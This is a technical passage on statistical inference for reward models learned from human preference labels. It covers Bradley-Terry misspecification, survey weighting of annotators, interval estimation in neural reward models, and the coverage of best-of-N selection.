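Two of the three groups rank a above b, so the population prefers a to b at a rate of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63. The rates for b over c and c over a are also 0.63, and the log-odds are 0.55 for each pair. No ranking of the three responses agrees with all three majorities, although each group's ranking is consistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that they can also arise within one person who attends to different qualities in different comparisons.

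If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. The table shows the results when a simple random sample of people each label one randomly chosen pair.

| Labels | Half-width of 90% interval | Contains the pseudo-true contrast, 0 | Contains the population's log-odds, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | 90% | 56% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 90% | 4% |
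| 3,000 | 0.08 | 90% | almost 0% |

The interval is calibrated for the best-fitting contrast, but a developer would be wrong to read it as evidence that people are indifferent between a and b.

Here the model predicts 0.5 for every pair, so each label misses its prediction by exactly 0.5. The squared error, 0.25, equals the curvature, 0.5 × 0.5, so J equals H and the sandwich standard errors match the model-based ones. The gap that King and Roberts treat as a symptom of misspecification is therefore absent, although the model is wrong about every pair.

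Using 90% for every pair is a simplification. If each group followed a Bradley-Terry model and preferred each response to the next one in its ranking 90% of the time, it would prefer its top response to its bottom one 99% of the time. Every majority would then be 60%, and the fitted rewards would again be equal.

### Which pairs the annotators compared

Suppose the developer never asks anyone to compare c with a. The model can fit the other two pairs perfectly, with a ahead of b by 0.55 and b ahead of c by 0.55. It then predicts that 75% of people prefer a to c, but only 37% do. Leaving out a different pair would put b or c on top instead. Rescaling doesn't help, because the model fits every comparison in the data.

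A theorem by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates, explains what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers from a mixed population. The Borda count of a response, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the model has a separate reward for each response, the best fit satisfies

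average over alternatives y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Borda count of y.

The left side rises with r(y), so the fitted rewards rank the responses by their Borda counts. Correct sampling weights replace the annotator pool's Borda counts with the population's, but they don't change the voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this rule as favouring options that are broadly acceptable over those with deep support or those that win pairwise votes.

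A Borda count depends on how often each alternative appears. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups in which raising a third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. To see how common such changes are, they estimated each political group's rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. A different sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The survey respondents chose among options instead of comparing pairs, so these figures depend on the assumed choice model.

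An analyst can remove the dependence on how the data were collected by fixing a reference distribution of comparisons in advance. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its scores as the Bradley-Terry scores closest to the population's log-odds, with every pair weighted equally. Weighting each label by the inverse of its second-stage probability, as Chatbot Arena does, has a similar effect, but neither method can supply data on pairs that nobody compared. An analyst can also refit the model under several plausible distributions of comparisons. A contrast that moves by much more than its standard error fails the test of Buja and colleagues.

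### Annotators who differ only in consistency

People may agree on which response is better but differ in how reliably they choose it. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model this with a scale s(x) that depends on an annotator's characteristics x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(s(x) × [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]).

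The scale s is called rationality. A large s means that the annotator nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, and s = 0 means that the annotator chooses at random. Both the scale and the reward are linear in known features. The target is the shared reward function r. One part of the scale is fixed in advance because doubling s and halving r would otherwise leave every prediction unchanged.

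Differences in consistency also make the ordinary Bradley-Terry model wrong. If the shared contrast between two responses is 1, and half the population has a scale of 2 and half a scale of 0.5, the population's log-odds are 1.11. If the shared contrast is 2, they are 1.79, which is less than twice 1.11. But as long as every scale is positive, a better response is more likely than a worse one to beat any given alternative, so its Borda count is also higher. Differences in consistency therefore distort the sizes of the fitted contrasts but not the ranking, whereas differences in taste can change both.

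The log-likelihood is convex in the reward parameters for a fixed scale and in the scale parameters for fixed rewards, but not in both jointly. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate gradient steps between the two sets. They prove that this converges from a good enough starting point and that the resulting estimates are normally distributed in large samples. Their intervals use the inverse of the information matrix, which corresponds to H⁻¹, rather than the sandwich, so they rely on independent labels and a correct model.

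With data simulated from the model itself, using 200 to 600 comparisons and 2,000 repetitions, 95% intervals for the parameters had average coverage between 94.8% and 95.8%. Coverage for the rewards of four test responses ranged from 91.7% to 95.3% and was close to nominal at the largest sample size. These results confirm the theory when its assumptions hold, but the simulations did not include cases where they fail.

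Liu, Lu and Sun fitted the model to 42,306 PRISM comparisons from about 1,500 annotators. They estimated higher rationality for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group (coefficient 0.283, interval 0.277 to 0.289). The interval was computed as if the comparisons were independent, but each annotator supplied about 28 on average, and a person's age is the same in all of them. Resampling annotators would probably give a much wider interval.

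Their intervals for reward contrasts may instead be too wide. When the answers come from two different language models, they add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the models wrote the answers independently. But both reward estimates use the same fitted parameters, so their errors are correlated. The variance of the contrast should be computed from the difference between the two feature vectors, and it can be far smaller than the sum when the vectors are similar. In one of their examples, the estimated difference is 0.02 and the interval runs from −1.14 to 1.18.

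The scale also changes how much each annotator counts. For nearly equal responses, an annotator with a scale of 0.5 contributes a quarter as much curvature as one with a scale of 1. An analyst who adds sampling weights would multiply them by this factor, so a group of less consistent annotators would influence the shared rewards less than its population share suggests. This improves precision without changing the target if the model is right, but if the group has different tastes, it brings back the imbalance the weights were meant to remove.

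In the two-group example, the model can represent a difference in taste as irrationality. A scale of 1 for A and −0.61 for B matches both groups' choices between responses 1 and 2. But a negative scale reverses every preference, so the model would also predict that members of B prefer wrong answers to right ones. With data on many kinds of comparison, the fit would more likely have a low positive scale for B and rewards that match A's taste wherever the groups disagree.

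### Averaging contrasts

Shirali and colleagues propose a different target, the average of people's own rewards. In the two-group example, this gives 0.27 instead of 0.20. They argue that the average is the natural choice among rules that always give a definite answer. Choices identify each group's rewards only up to a constant, so adding a constant to one group's rewards should not change the combined ranking. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards meet this requirement.

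Maximising the reward of the worst-off group, for example, fails it, because the choice depends on which response the analyst gives a reward of zero. If the analyst sets the reward of response 2 to zero in both groups, response 1 has a reward of 1.39 in A and −0.85 in B. The worst-off group gets −0.85 from response 1 and 0 from response 2, so the rule picks response 2. If the analyst sets the reward of response 1 to zero instead, the worst-off group gets 0 from response 1 and −1.39 from response 2, so the rule picks response 1. The labels are the same in both cases. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz study MaxMin-RLHF, a method with this target that fits a reward model for each group. They find that it performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, and they propose learning features that the groups share. An analyst who uses such a method has to justify a common zero point, which survey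 weighting can't provide.

Anonymous labels do not determine the average contrast. Suppose the population chooses response 1 at a rate of 0.55 and consists of two groups of equal size. If both groups choose it at that rate, the average contrast is 0.20. If their rates are 0.80 and 0.30, the average is 0.27, and if they are 0.90 and 0.20, it is 0.41. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no algorithm can reliably learn even the ranking of responses by average reward.

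Reweighting annotators does not solve the problem either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that reweighting affects the result only through the label frequencies for each query. To make the fitted contrast between responses 1 and 2 equal the average contrast of 0.27, group A would need 53% of the weight. For responses 3 and 2, it would need 61%, so a single sampling weight per annotator cannot match both contrasts.

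The average can be estimated if we know who supplied each label. One way is to have a member of every group label each comparison and keep only the unanimous verdicts. In the two-group example, both members prefer response 1 with probability 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 and response 2 with probability 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The logarithm of 0.24/0.14 is 0.54, which is the sum of the groups' contrasts and twice their average. This method discards the other 62% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that when a language model is trained directly on preferences from more than three groups, any loss that depends on the comparison only through the model's probabilities must ignore split verdicts to find the right answer.

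They tested this by relabelling Anthropic's HH dataset with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous verdicts.

A cheaper approximation needs only pairs of labels from the same person. These show how much contrasts vary between people, and the population's rate is roughly

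σ(average contrast) + ½ σ″(average contrast) × variance of the contrasts.

In the example, the first term is 0.567 and the second is −0.021. Their sum of 0.546 is close to the true 0.55, so an analyst who knows the rate and the variance can solve for the average contrast. The approximation gets worse as people's contrasts vary more.

The average contrast also has problems as a target. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer response 2, with a contrast of 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive and prefer response 1, with a contrast of 10.5. Response 2 wins 56% of the votes, but the average contrast favours response 1 by 0.60. This is not necessarily a fair way to protect the minority, because a contrast measures how consistently people choose rather than how strongly they feel. A contrast of 10.5 means that a member of the minority would choose response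 2 about once in 36,000 comparisons. If they chose it once in 50, the average would favour response 2. An analyst would need about 270 minority labels, all for response 1, to be reasonably sure that the average favours response 1.

The population's average contrast also depends on how finely the analyst divides the population. Suppose group B's rate of 0.30 comes from two equal subgroups with rates of 0.10 and 0.50. The subgroups' contrasts average −1.10, while the contrast for group B as a whole is −0.85. Splitting the group therefore lowers the population's average contrast from 0.27 to 0.14, although the population's preference rate remains 0.55.

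### Group rewards, juries and proportional shares

A developer can also fit rewards for each group and weight the groups' predicted votes by their population shares, which survey statisticians call poststratification. In the cyclic example, three sufficiently flexible group models would predict each group's choices and recover all three majorities of 63%. Poststratification requires the likelihood to hold within each group and the intervals for the group effects to be reliable, which they often were not in the survey simulations.

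The HUMAINE leaderboard applies this approach to whole language models, adjusting for voters' age, ethnic and political groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports data from 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The developers' post *HUMAINE* defines the published score as the number of points a model would expect in a tournament against every other model, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 27 models, the maximum is 26. This score is a Borda count for the target population, with every opponent counting equally. The developers calculate it for each posterior draw after poststratification and report the mean and an interval. The interval therefore refers to expected votes, which have a clear meaning even when no single set of scores could describe all voters.

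Another option is to let individual reward models vote. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Rachel Freedman, 2026), each annotator's reward is a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions. A jury of these models ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. The rule is mainly instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. Freedman uses it because language models often produce near-copies of a response, and adding a near-copy doesn't change the outcome. In a test with simulated annotators from different centuries, both the jury's make-up and the voting rule substantially affected the results.

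For a jury, the target is the response that would win if the whole population voted under the chosen rule. Sampling weights could set each group's share of the jury. But when two responses are nearly tied, a small change in the parameters can change the winner, so the large-sample theory for smooth functions of the parameters does not give a calibrated interval for the winner. An analyst could report how often each response wins across rescaled posterior draws, although these frequencies would not automatically have correct coverage.

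*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims for proportional representation of opinion groups instead of a single winner. In the cyclic example, each response is the favourite of a third of the population, so the model would give each one a third of the time. The method can also move gradually from proportionality towards the response that beats every other in pairwise votes, though the cyclic example has no such response. If a developer fed the method weighted preference rates, the range of group sizes it infers would describe the target population instead of the annotator pool. Some of that range would remain no matter how many labels the developer collected, because pairwise comparisons do not fully determine the group sizes.

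The choice between these targets depends partly on why the labels were collected. Coyne points out that even with a representative pool, the reward model may not properly account for people's differences. If annotators provide evidence about a fact, their disagreements are mostly errors, and the shared ranking of Liu, Lu and Sun is a reasonable target. If their authority comes from representing the public, a minority's labels are not errors, and the developer must choose a rule for combining labels, such as vote shares or proportional representation, before anyone can say what a 90% credible set should contain.

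## Weighting and rescaling in neural reward models

The survey simulations used models with far fewer parameters than respondents, fitted until the weighted scores summed to zero. A neural reward model can have billions of parameters, and developers often stop training it well before that point. The weights may then have little effect, H may have no usable inverse, and there may be too few annotators to estimate J.

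### Weights that fade during training

In the two-group example, all 1,000 annotators label the same comparison. No reward model can fit both the 700 votes for response 1 and the 300 for response 2, so the weights determine the trade-off between them. In PRISM, by contrast, participants held their own conversations, and few comparisons have more than one label. A flexible network can fit every label in such data, and then there is no trade-off for the weights to affect.

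Training lowers the loss on a label by raising its margin m, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. For large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), so a label with weight w has a loss of about

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 4 thus has the same effect as subtracting 1.39 from the margin. This matters when margins are around 2, but hardly at all when they are around 50. If the network can fit every label, the margins keep growing as long as training continues.

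Byrd and Lipton (2018) observed this fading in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer tracked them. Networks trained with different class weights agreed with each other about as often (82%) as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

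Flipping 5% of the labels did not restore the effect, because the networks fitted the flipped labels too. Preference labels are much noisier than that. *PEBS* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model on PRISM, and the model correctly predicted only 64% of the labels from people left out of the training data. A reward model that fits every training label has therefore memorised a lot of noise.

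Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the finding theoretically. When a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin to the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 4 is equivalent to adding three copies of it, which does not move that boundary.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the fading effect of weights to the loss function rather than the number of parameters. If the loss falls as 1/m for large margins m, a label with weight 4 has a loss of 4/m, the same as an unweighted label with a quarter of the margin, and this effect does not fade as margins grow. In their image experiments, a loss of this kind raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.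 But the contrasts of a reward model trained this way no longer equal log-odds, and its weighted loss no longer estimates the population's log-likelihood. The weights that worked in their theory were also roughly the cubes of the usual ones, so a ratio of 4 would become 64.

More recent work supports the distinction between early and late training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by step 70. In a simplified model, they proved that weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same predictions.

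These experiments weighted classes of labels. Weighting annotators is different because members of A and B may give opposite labels to very similar comparisons, but the argument about growing margins still applies if the network can distinguish those comparisons.

### Short training and penalties on the parameters

Reward models may not train long enough for the weights' effect to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune it for three or four passes over the data, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Sana and colleagues made two passes over the full PRISM data, so their sortition weights were probably still having an effect. The size of that effect would then depend on when training stopped, which is unrelated to the annotators' inclusion probabilities.

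A penalty on large parameters also keeps margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the L2 penalty helped.

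The strength of the regularization penalty partly determines how much the survey weights affect the fit. Suppose two labels each have their own parameter, and the loss for a label with weight w and margin m is w log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²/2. With λ = 0.1, weights of 0.625 and 2.5 give margins of 1.32 and 2.29, a ratio of 1.7. With λ = 0.001, the margins are 4.85 and 6.03, a ratio of 1.2. Developers normally choose λ to improve predictions on held-out labels from the same pool, which can weaken the correction needed to represent the target population.

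The best evidence that weights can help a neural reward model comes from correcting for changes in the language model, rather than for non-random annotator samples. As reinforcement learning changes a language model, its responses become less like the ones people labelled. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current language model was more likely to produce. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% under standard training.

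However, they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce their variance, which would shrink the ratio of 4 between the weights for B and A to 1.001. Much of the improvement also came from changing the penalty that keeps the language model near a reference. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the penalty and keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain.

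### A linear reward on frozen features

The simplest way to make the survey theory apply again is to freeze the network and train only a linear final layer. The reward is then θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is the network's feature vector, and fitting θ is a weighted logistic regression. With a small L2 penalty, the loss has a single minimum that standard software can find.

The effect of the weights can still fade if the layer has enough features to fit every label. If labels are assigned at random and the feature vectors have no special alignment, Cover's theorem gives a linear model with d features a 50% chance of being able to fit 2d comparisons perfectly. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 4,096 neurons per layer for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Sana and colleagues used, so the 50% point is 8,192 comparisons. Real preferences are more predictable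 than random labels, so the actual limit is higher. Their panel's 5,737 comparisons are below it, so a linear layer could probably fit them all. The full pool's 57,750 comparisons are well above 8,192.

Even when the layer cannot fit every label, the usual weights may be too weak. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a linear final layer that separates a common class from a rare one. If the rare class makes up a share q of the examples and there are δ features per example, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

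(1 − q)/q + ((1 − q)/q − 1) × δ/(2q − δ).

With unlimited data, δ is zero and the weight is the usual ratio of the class sizes. With a rare class of 20% and one feature for every five examples, the formula gives a weight of 7 instead of 4. If δ is at least 2q, no finite weight equalises the errors. The result assumes a squared loss and normally distributed features, and equalising error rates is a different goal from matching the population, so it does not justify replacing a survey weight of 4 with 7. But it shows that theory for a fixed number of parameters can be misleading when there are only a few comparisons per feature. With 4,096 features, the full PRISM pool has about 14 comparisons per feature.

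Frozen features also limit the reward functions the model can represent, so the estimate may converge to a pseudo-true reward that does not match the population's preferences. If the developer tuned the features on the same labels, an interval computed with the features held fixed omits the uncertainty from that tuning.

### Curvature away from an optimum

For a network trained throughout, a label with weight w, margin m and predicted probability p contributes

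w p(1 − p) g gᵀ − w(1 − p) ∇²m

to H, where g is the gradient of the margin and ∇²m is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first part cannot be negative, but each label supplies curvature in only one direction. The 57,750 PRISM comparisons can therefore supply it in at most 57,750 of the roughly 8 billion directions in the parameter space. The second part is zero for a linear reward but can have either sign for a network. H may then have negative eigenvalues, and its inverse is not a covariance.

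Analysts commonly drop the second part and add a ridge term, λI, to the first, where I is the identity matrix. This makes H invertible and is equivalent to a normal prior with variance 1/λ. In directions where the labels supply no curvature, the spread of the posterior then comes entirely from the prior. If the network fits every label almost perfectly, p is close to 1 and the labels supply almost no curvature in any direction.

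Early stopping causes a separate problem because it breaks the sandwich covariance's assumption that the weighted scores sum to zero at the estimate. Suppose that, in the two-group example with 1,000 labels and random entry, training starts from a contrast of zero and stops halfway to the optimum. The estimate then averages 0.10 instead of 0.20, and its standard deviation is 0.041 instead of 0.082. H and J evaluated at the stopping point still imply a standard deviation of about 0.080. The resulting nominal 90% interval is almost twice as wide as the estimate's variation requires, but it covers the population's contrast only about 78% of the time, and almost never with 10,000 labels.

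### More parameters than annotators

An estimate of J from R annotators has rank at most R − 1, because it combines R vectors, one for each annotator's total score, and these sum to zero at the optimum. For the 1,394 raters in the sortition study, the rank is at most 1,393. The half-sampling step of the rescaling algorithm can lower this limit further, to 99 with 100 half-samples.

For a final layer with 4,096 features, the estimated J is therefore zero in at least 2,703 directions. The usual Cholesky decomposition fails because it requires a matrix with no zero eigenvalues. Other matrix square roots exist, but the rescaled draws still have no spread in those directions. A joint credible set for all the parameters is then flat in those directions and has essentially no chance of containing the truth.

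Adding a ridge term only to H does not solve this. The prior-curvature adjustment also adds λI to J, which restores some spread to the draws, but the spread can still be far too small. Suppose that in some direction H and the true J both equal 100, the estimated J is zero, and λ is 1. The correct standard deviation under the adjustment is √101/101 = 0.0995, but the estimated one is 1/101 = 0.0099, about a tenth of the correct value.

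Sparse data also make the individual scores too small, because the analyst computes them from labels that the model has already partly fitted. In ordinary linear regression with n independent observations and d parameters, the average squared residual is smaller than the true variance by a fraction d/n. With 57,750 comparisons and 4,096 features, that fraction would be 7%. It can be larger for an annotator who writes about unusual subjects, because few other people's labels constrain the fit on those subjects. An analyst can reduce this problem by computing each person's scores from a model fitted without that person's labels.

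### Rescaling one contrast at a time

A developer can compute an interval for one reward contrast without the whole matrix J. For a linear reward, let z* = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) be the feature difference for the comparison of interest, so the estimated contrast is ĉ = θ̂ᵀz*. For annotator i's comparison j, let z_ij be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The calculation has three steps.

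1. Solve Hu = z* for the vector u, where H includes any ridge term.
2. For each annotator, compute a_i = w_i Σ_j (1 − p_ij) uᵀz_ij.
3. Compute V = R/(R − 1) × Σ_i (a_i − ā)², where ā is the average of the a_i.

The 90% interval for the contrast is ĉ ± 1.645√V. Alternatively, the analyst can rescale posterior draws of the contrast by multiplying each draw's distance from ĉ by √(V / z*ᵀH⁻¹z*).

The number a_i is approximately how much the estimated contrast would change if annotator i left the pool. V is therefore based on the variance of R scalars, and the rank of J does not matter. In the earlier example of 50 people with 20 labels each, V averages about 0.037, which gives the correct standard deviation of 0.19. For 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, which a single computer can handle easily.

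The interval is valid for a contrast that the analyst chose without looking at the labels. Apart from the fitting problem just described, the estimated J is correct on average, but it is too large in some directions and zero in others. An analyst who searches for the contrasts with the narrowest intervals will mainly find directions where the estimate is too small.

*Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) uses a similar correction, multiplying the width of each parameter's interval by a separate factor. In two simulated examples, these factors were above 1 for every weighting method, so the uncorrected intervals were too narrow. The correction treats the weights as fixed, and when a classifier had estimated them, coverage stayed below the nominal 90% even after the correction.

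In principle, the formula extends to a full network if the gradient of each margin replaces its feature difference. Iterative methods can solve for u without storing H. But a_i would then be a prediction about retraining a network, and such predictions can be poor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tested them in four language models by upweighting or deleting training examples with high predicted influence. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and larger weights did not consistently produce larger effects.

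### A posterior over part of the network

Another way to reduce the number of parameters is to allow uncertainty in only a few directions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, first train the whole reward network on a small dataset and record its parameters along the way. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which they moved. The method then represents the parameters as

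θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* is the initial solution, the columns of A are the chosen directions, and z is a short vector with a normal posterior. Each new comparison updates this posterior. In simulated control tasks, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four other Bayesian approaches and was much faster.

Survey rescaling would fit into this set-up. An analyst with 1,394 annotators could choose 50 directions and compute H and J for z alone, giving two 50-by-50 matrices that would normally be invertible. The Laplace approximation would simplify the procedure further by replacing the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak, with covariance H⁻¹. Draws from that distribution, once rescaled, follow a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance.

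The resulting interval treats everything outside the 50 directions as known. If groups A and B differ mainly in a direction missing from the training path because B supplied few of the early labels, the interval could be narrow and wrong, and the weights could not correct its centre. Choosing the directions from weighted training would help, but the choice would still vary from one annotator pool to another, and the formula for J does not include that variation. Zhou and Biyik designed their method to choose informative comparisons, so their experiments did not measure coverage under unequal selection of annotators.

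### Refitting on resampled annotators

An analyst can avoid computing H and J by retraining the reward model many times. Each time, the analyst draws R annotators with replacement, keeps all of each person's labels, recalculates the survey weights and retrains the model with a new random seed. The spread of a contrast across these models includes variation between annotators, uncertainty in the estimated survey weights and randomness in training.

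Refitting also works with early stopping, in a limited sense. The interval is for the average contrast that the same training recipe would produce across many annotator pools of the same size. If stopping shrinks that contrast from 0.20 to 0.10, refitting gives an interval around 0.10 rather than 0.20. Refitting also requires perhaps 100 training runs, although retraining only a final layer takes much less compute.

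Some survey methods use the weights to decide whom to resample. *Model-based inference in complex surveys through targeted resampling of weights* (2025) describes one that uses a weighted Bayesian bootstrap to generate samples resembling the population. The analyst can then fit a model to these samples without weights. But if weights don't affect a network's fit, duplicates may not affect it either. In the two-group example, drawing 1,000 people with probabilities proportional to their weights gives each group half of the draws on average. The draws include about 372 different members of A and 184 of B, so B supplies only a third of the distinct people.

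Dropping people avoids duplicates. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class clearly changed their networks' predictions, even where weighting the loss did not. A developer could keep all 200 members of B and a random 200 of A, but discarding the other 600 people's labels would raise the standard error of the estimated preference rate from 0.018 to 0.022. The single panel of Sana and colleagues also replaces weights with a smaller, more balanced set of people, which may have contributed to its better results.

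### Published intervals for rewards

Liu, Lu and Sun have published the most direct experiments on intervals for language-model rewards. Their model lets annotators differ in consistency, and their experiments use a linear reward on the 2,048 frozen features of OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta. Their theory assumes a fixed number of parameters, a correctly specified model and independent comparisons drawn from one distribution. It does not include sampling weights.

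In their simulations, coverage of the parameters was close to 95%, but this test was easier than the real application. The simulated model had five parameters and 200 to 600 comparisons, or 40 to 120 per parameter. The PRISM model had about 16 training comparisons per reward feature. It also had more features than annotators, of whom there were roughly 1,500, so an estimate of J that kept each person's labels together would have been singular.

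Liu, Lu and Sun then compared two older language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. They counted a win when the 95% interval for the contrast excluded zero and half a win otherwise. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%. In one published example, both models gave a Bloody Mary recipe, and the interval for Zephyr's advantage ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

Its half-width is 1.16, almost the same as that of their interval from −1.14 to 1.18 for two film reviews, although the responses have little in common. This would happen if most of the variance came from a component shared by all feature vectors. Adding the two rewards' variances counts that component twice, but the single-contrast formula uses the feature difference, where it cancels.

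*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out cases. It treats a wide interval as a sign that a response's reward is noisy, and gives that response less influence when training the language model. Conformal guarantees normally require new cases to resemble the held-out ones. If the held-out cases come from an unrepresentative annotator pool, the interval describes how well the model predicts that pool's judgments.

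As of December 2026, no one appears to have published work applying survey rescaling to a reward model. Recent studies still use the algorithm on surveys, as in the childcare study *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts*. Apart from the weighted posteriors discussed above, the closest work in machine learning is *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which combines inverse-probability weights with bootstrap intervals. It estimates how groups of people would label texts by using human labels to correct a language model's labels, and the weights account for which texts received human labels. Sana and colleagues weight annotators but give no intervals for rewards, while Liu, Lu and Sun give intervals for rewards but do not weight annotators. In their review of the field, Liu, Shi and Sun describe valid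 inference with heterogeneous annotators and adaptively chosen comparisons as largely an open problem.

### Responses chosen for their high scores

Developers rarely care about a response fixed in advance. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. That answer tends to be good, but its score also tends to overestimate its reward.

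Suppose N responses are equally good, and their estimated contrasts with a reference response have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. The interval for the winner contains its true contrast only if the largest error is within 1.645 standard errors of zero, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.05^N.

| Number of responses | Average error of the winner, in standard errors | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
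|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 81% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 36% |
| 128 | 2.6 | 0.1% |

Rescaling gives each of the 128 intervals the intended 90% coverage on its own. The problem is milder if the errors are positively correlated, as they usually are for similar responses, or if one response is much better than the rest.

Liu, Lu and Sun tested a cautious version of best-of-N, which picks the response whose interval has the highest lower bound. They generated 128 responses to each of 805 prompts with a Mistral model and scored the selected responses with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. The table gives these scores.

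| Answers per prompt | Highest estimated reward | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

They also added the lower bound to three existing variants of best-of-N. Across all four methods and five values of N, the version with the bound scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons share prompts and answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 17 successes in 20 independent tests. The gains in the table were between 0.7% and 2.2%. Raising N from 40 to 128 lowered scores by about 50 points both with and without the bound, roughly ten times the gain from adding it. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a larger N makes it easier to find responses that exploit errors in the reward model, which is consistent with the decline.

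Ranking responses by a lower bound on their reward can change which one is selected only if some responses have wider intervals than others. These widths are partly arbitrary, because comparisons do not identify the absolute level of a reward. If a developer adds the same vector to the features of every response to a prompt, the differences in reward between responses stay the same, but the standard errors of the individual rewards change. Applying the lower bound to the difference in reward between each response and a fixed reference answer removes this problem.

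For a fixed list of responses, wider intervals can restore coverage. With 128 responses, widening the intervals from 1.645 to 3.36 standard errors ensures at least 90% coverage for all of them together, and so for the winner. Reinforcement learning searches far more responses. A bound that holds for every direction in a space of 2,048 features needs about 46 standard errors, which is too wide to be useful. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that cautious best-of-N approaches the best possible choice as the data grow, but their proof relies on a bound of this kind, which the 1.96 standard errors of an ordinary 95% interval would not satisfy.

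Splitting the annotators at random into two halves widens the interval less. The developer trains one reward model on the first half and uses it to choose a response or to train the language model. The developer then fits a second reward model to the other half and uses it to compute the interval for the chosen response's contrast. The second half's sampling errors did not affect the choice, so the response can be treated as fixed in advance. The interval is about 1.4 times as wide as one from all the annotators, whereas the correction for 128 responses makes it twice as wide.

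Splitting does not help with errors the two models share. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that an optimised language model may produce responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. Both halves of the pool then have few or no labels for such responses, and both models extrapolate in the same way. To check the result, the developer needs new labels on the optimised responses, preferably from a random sample of the target population.
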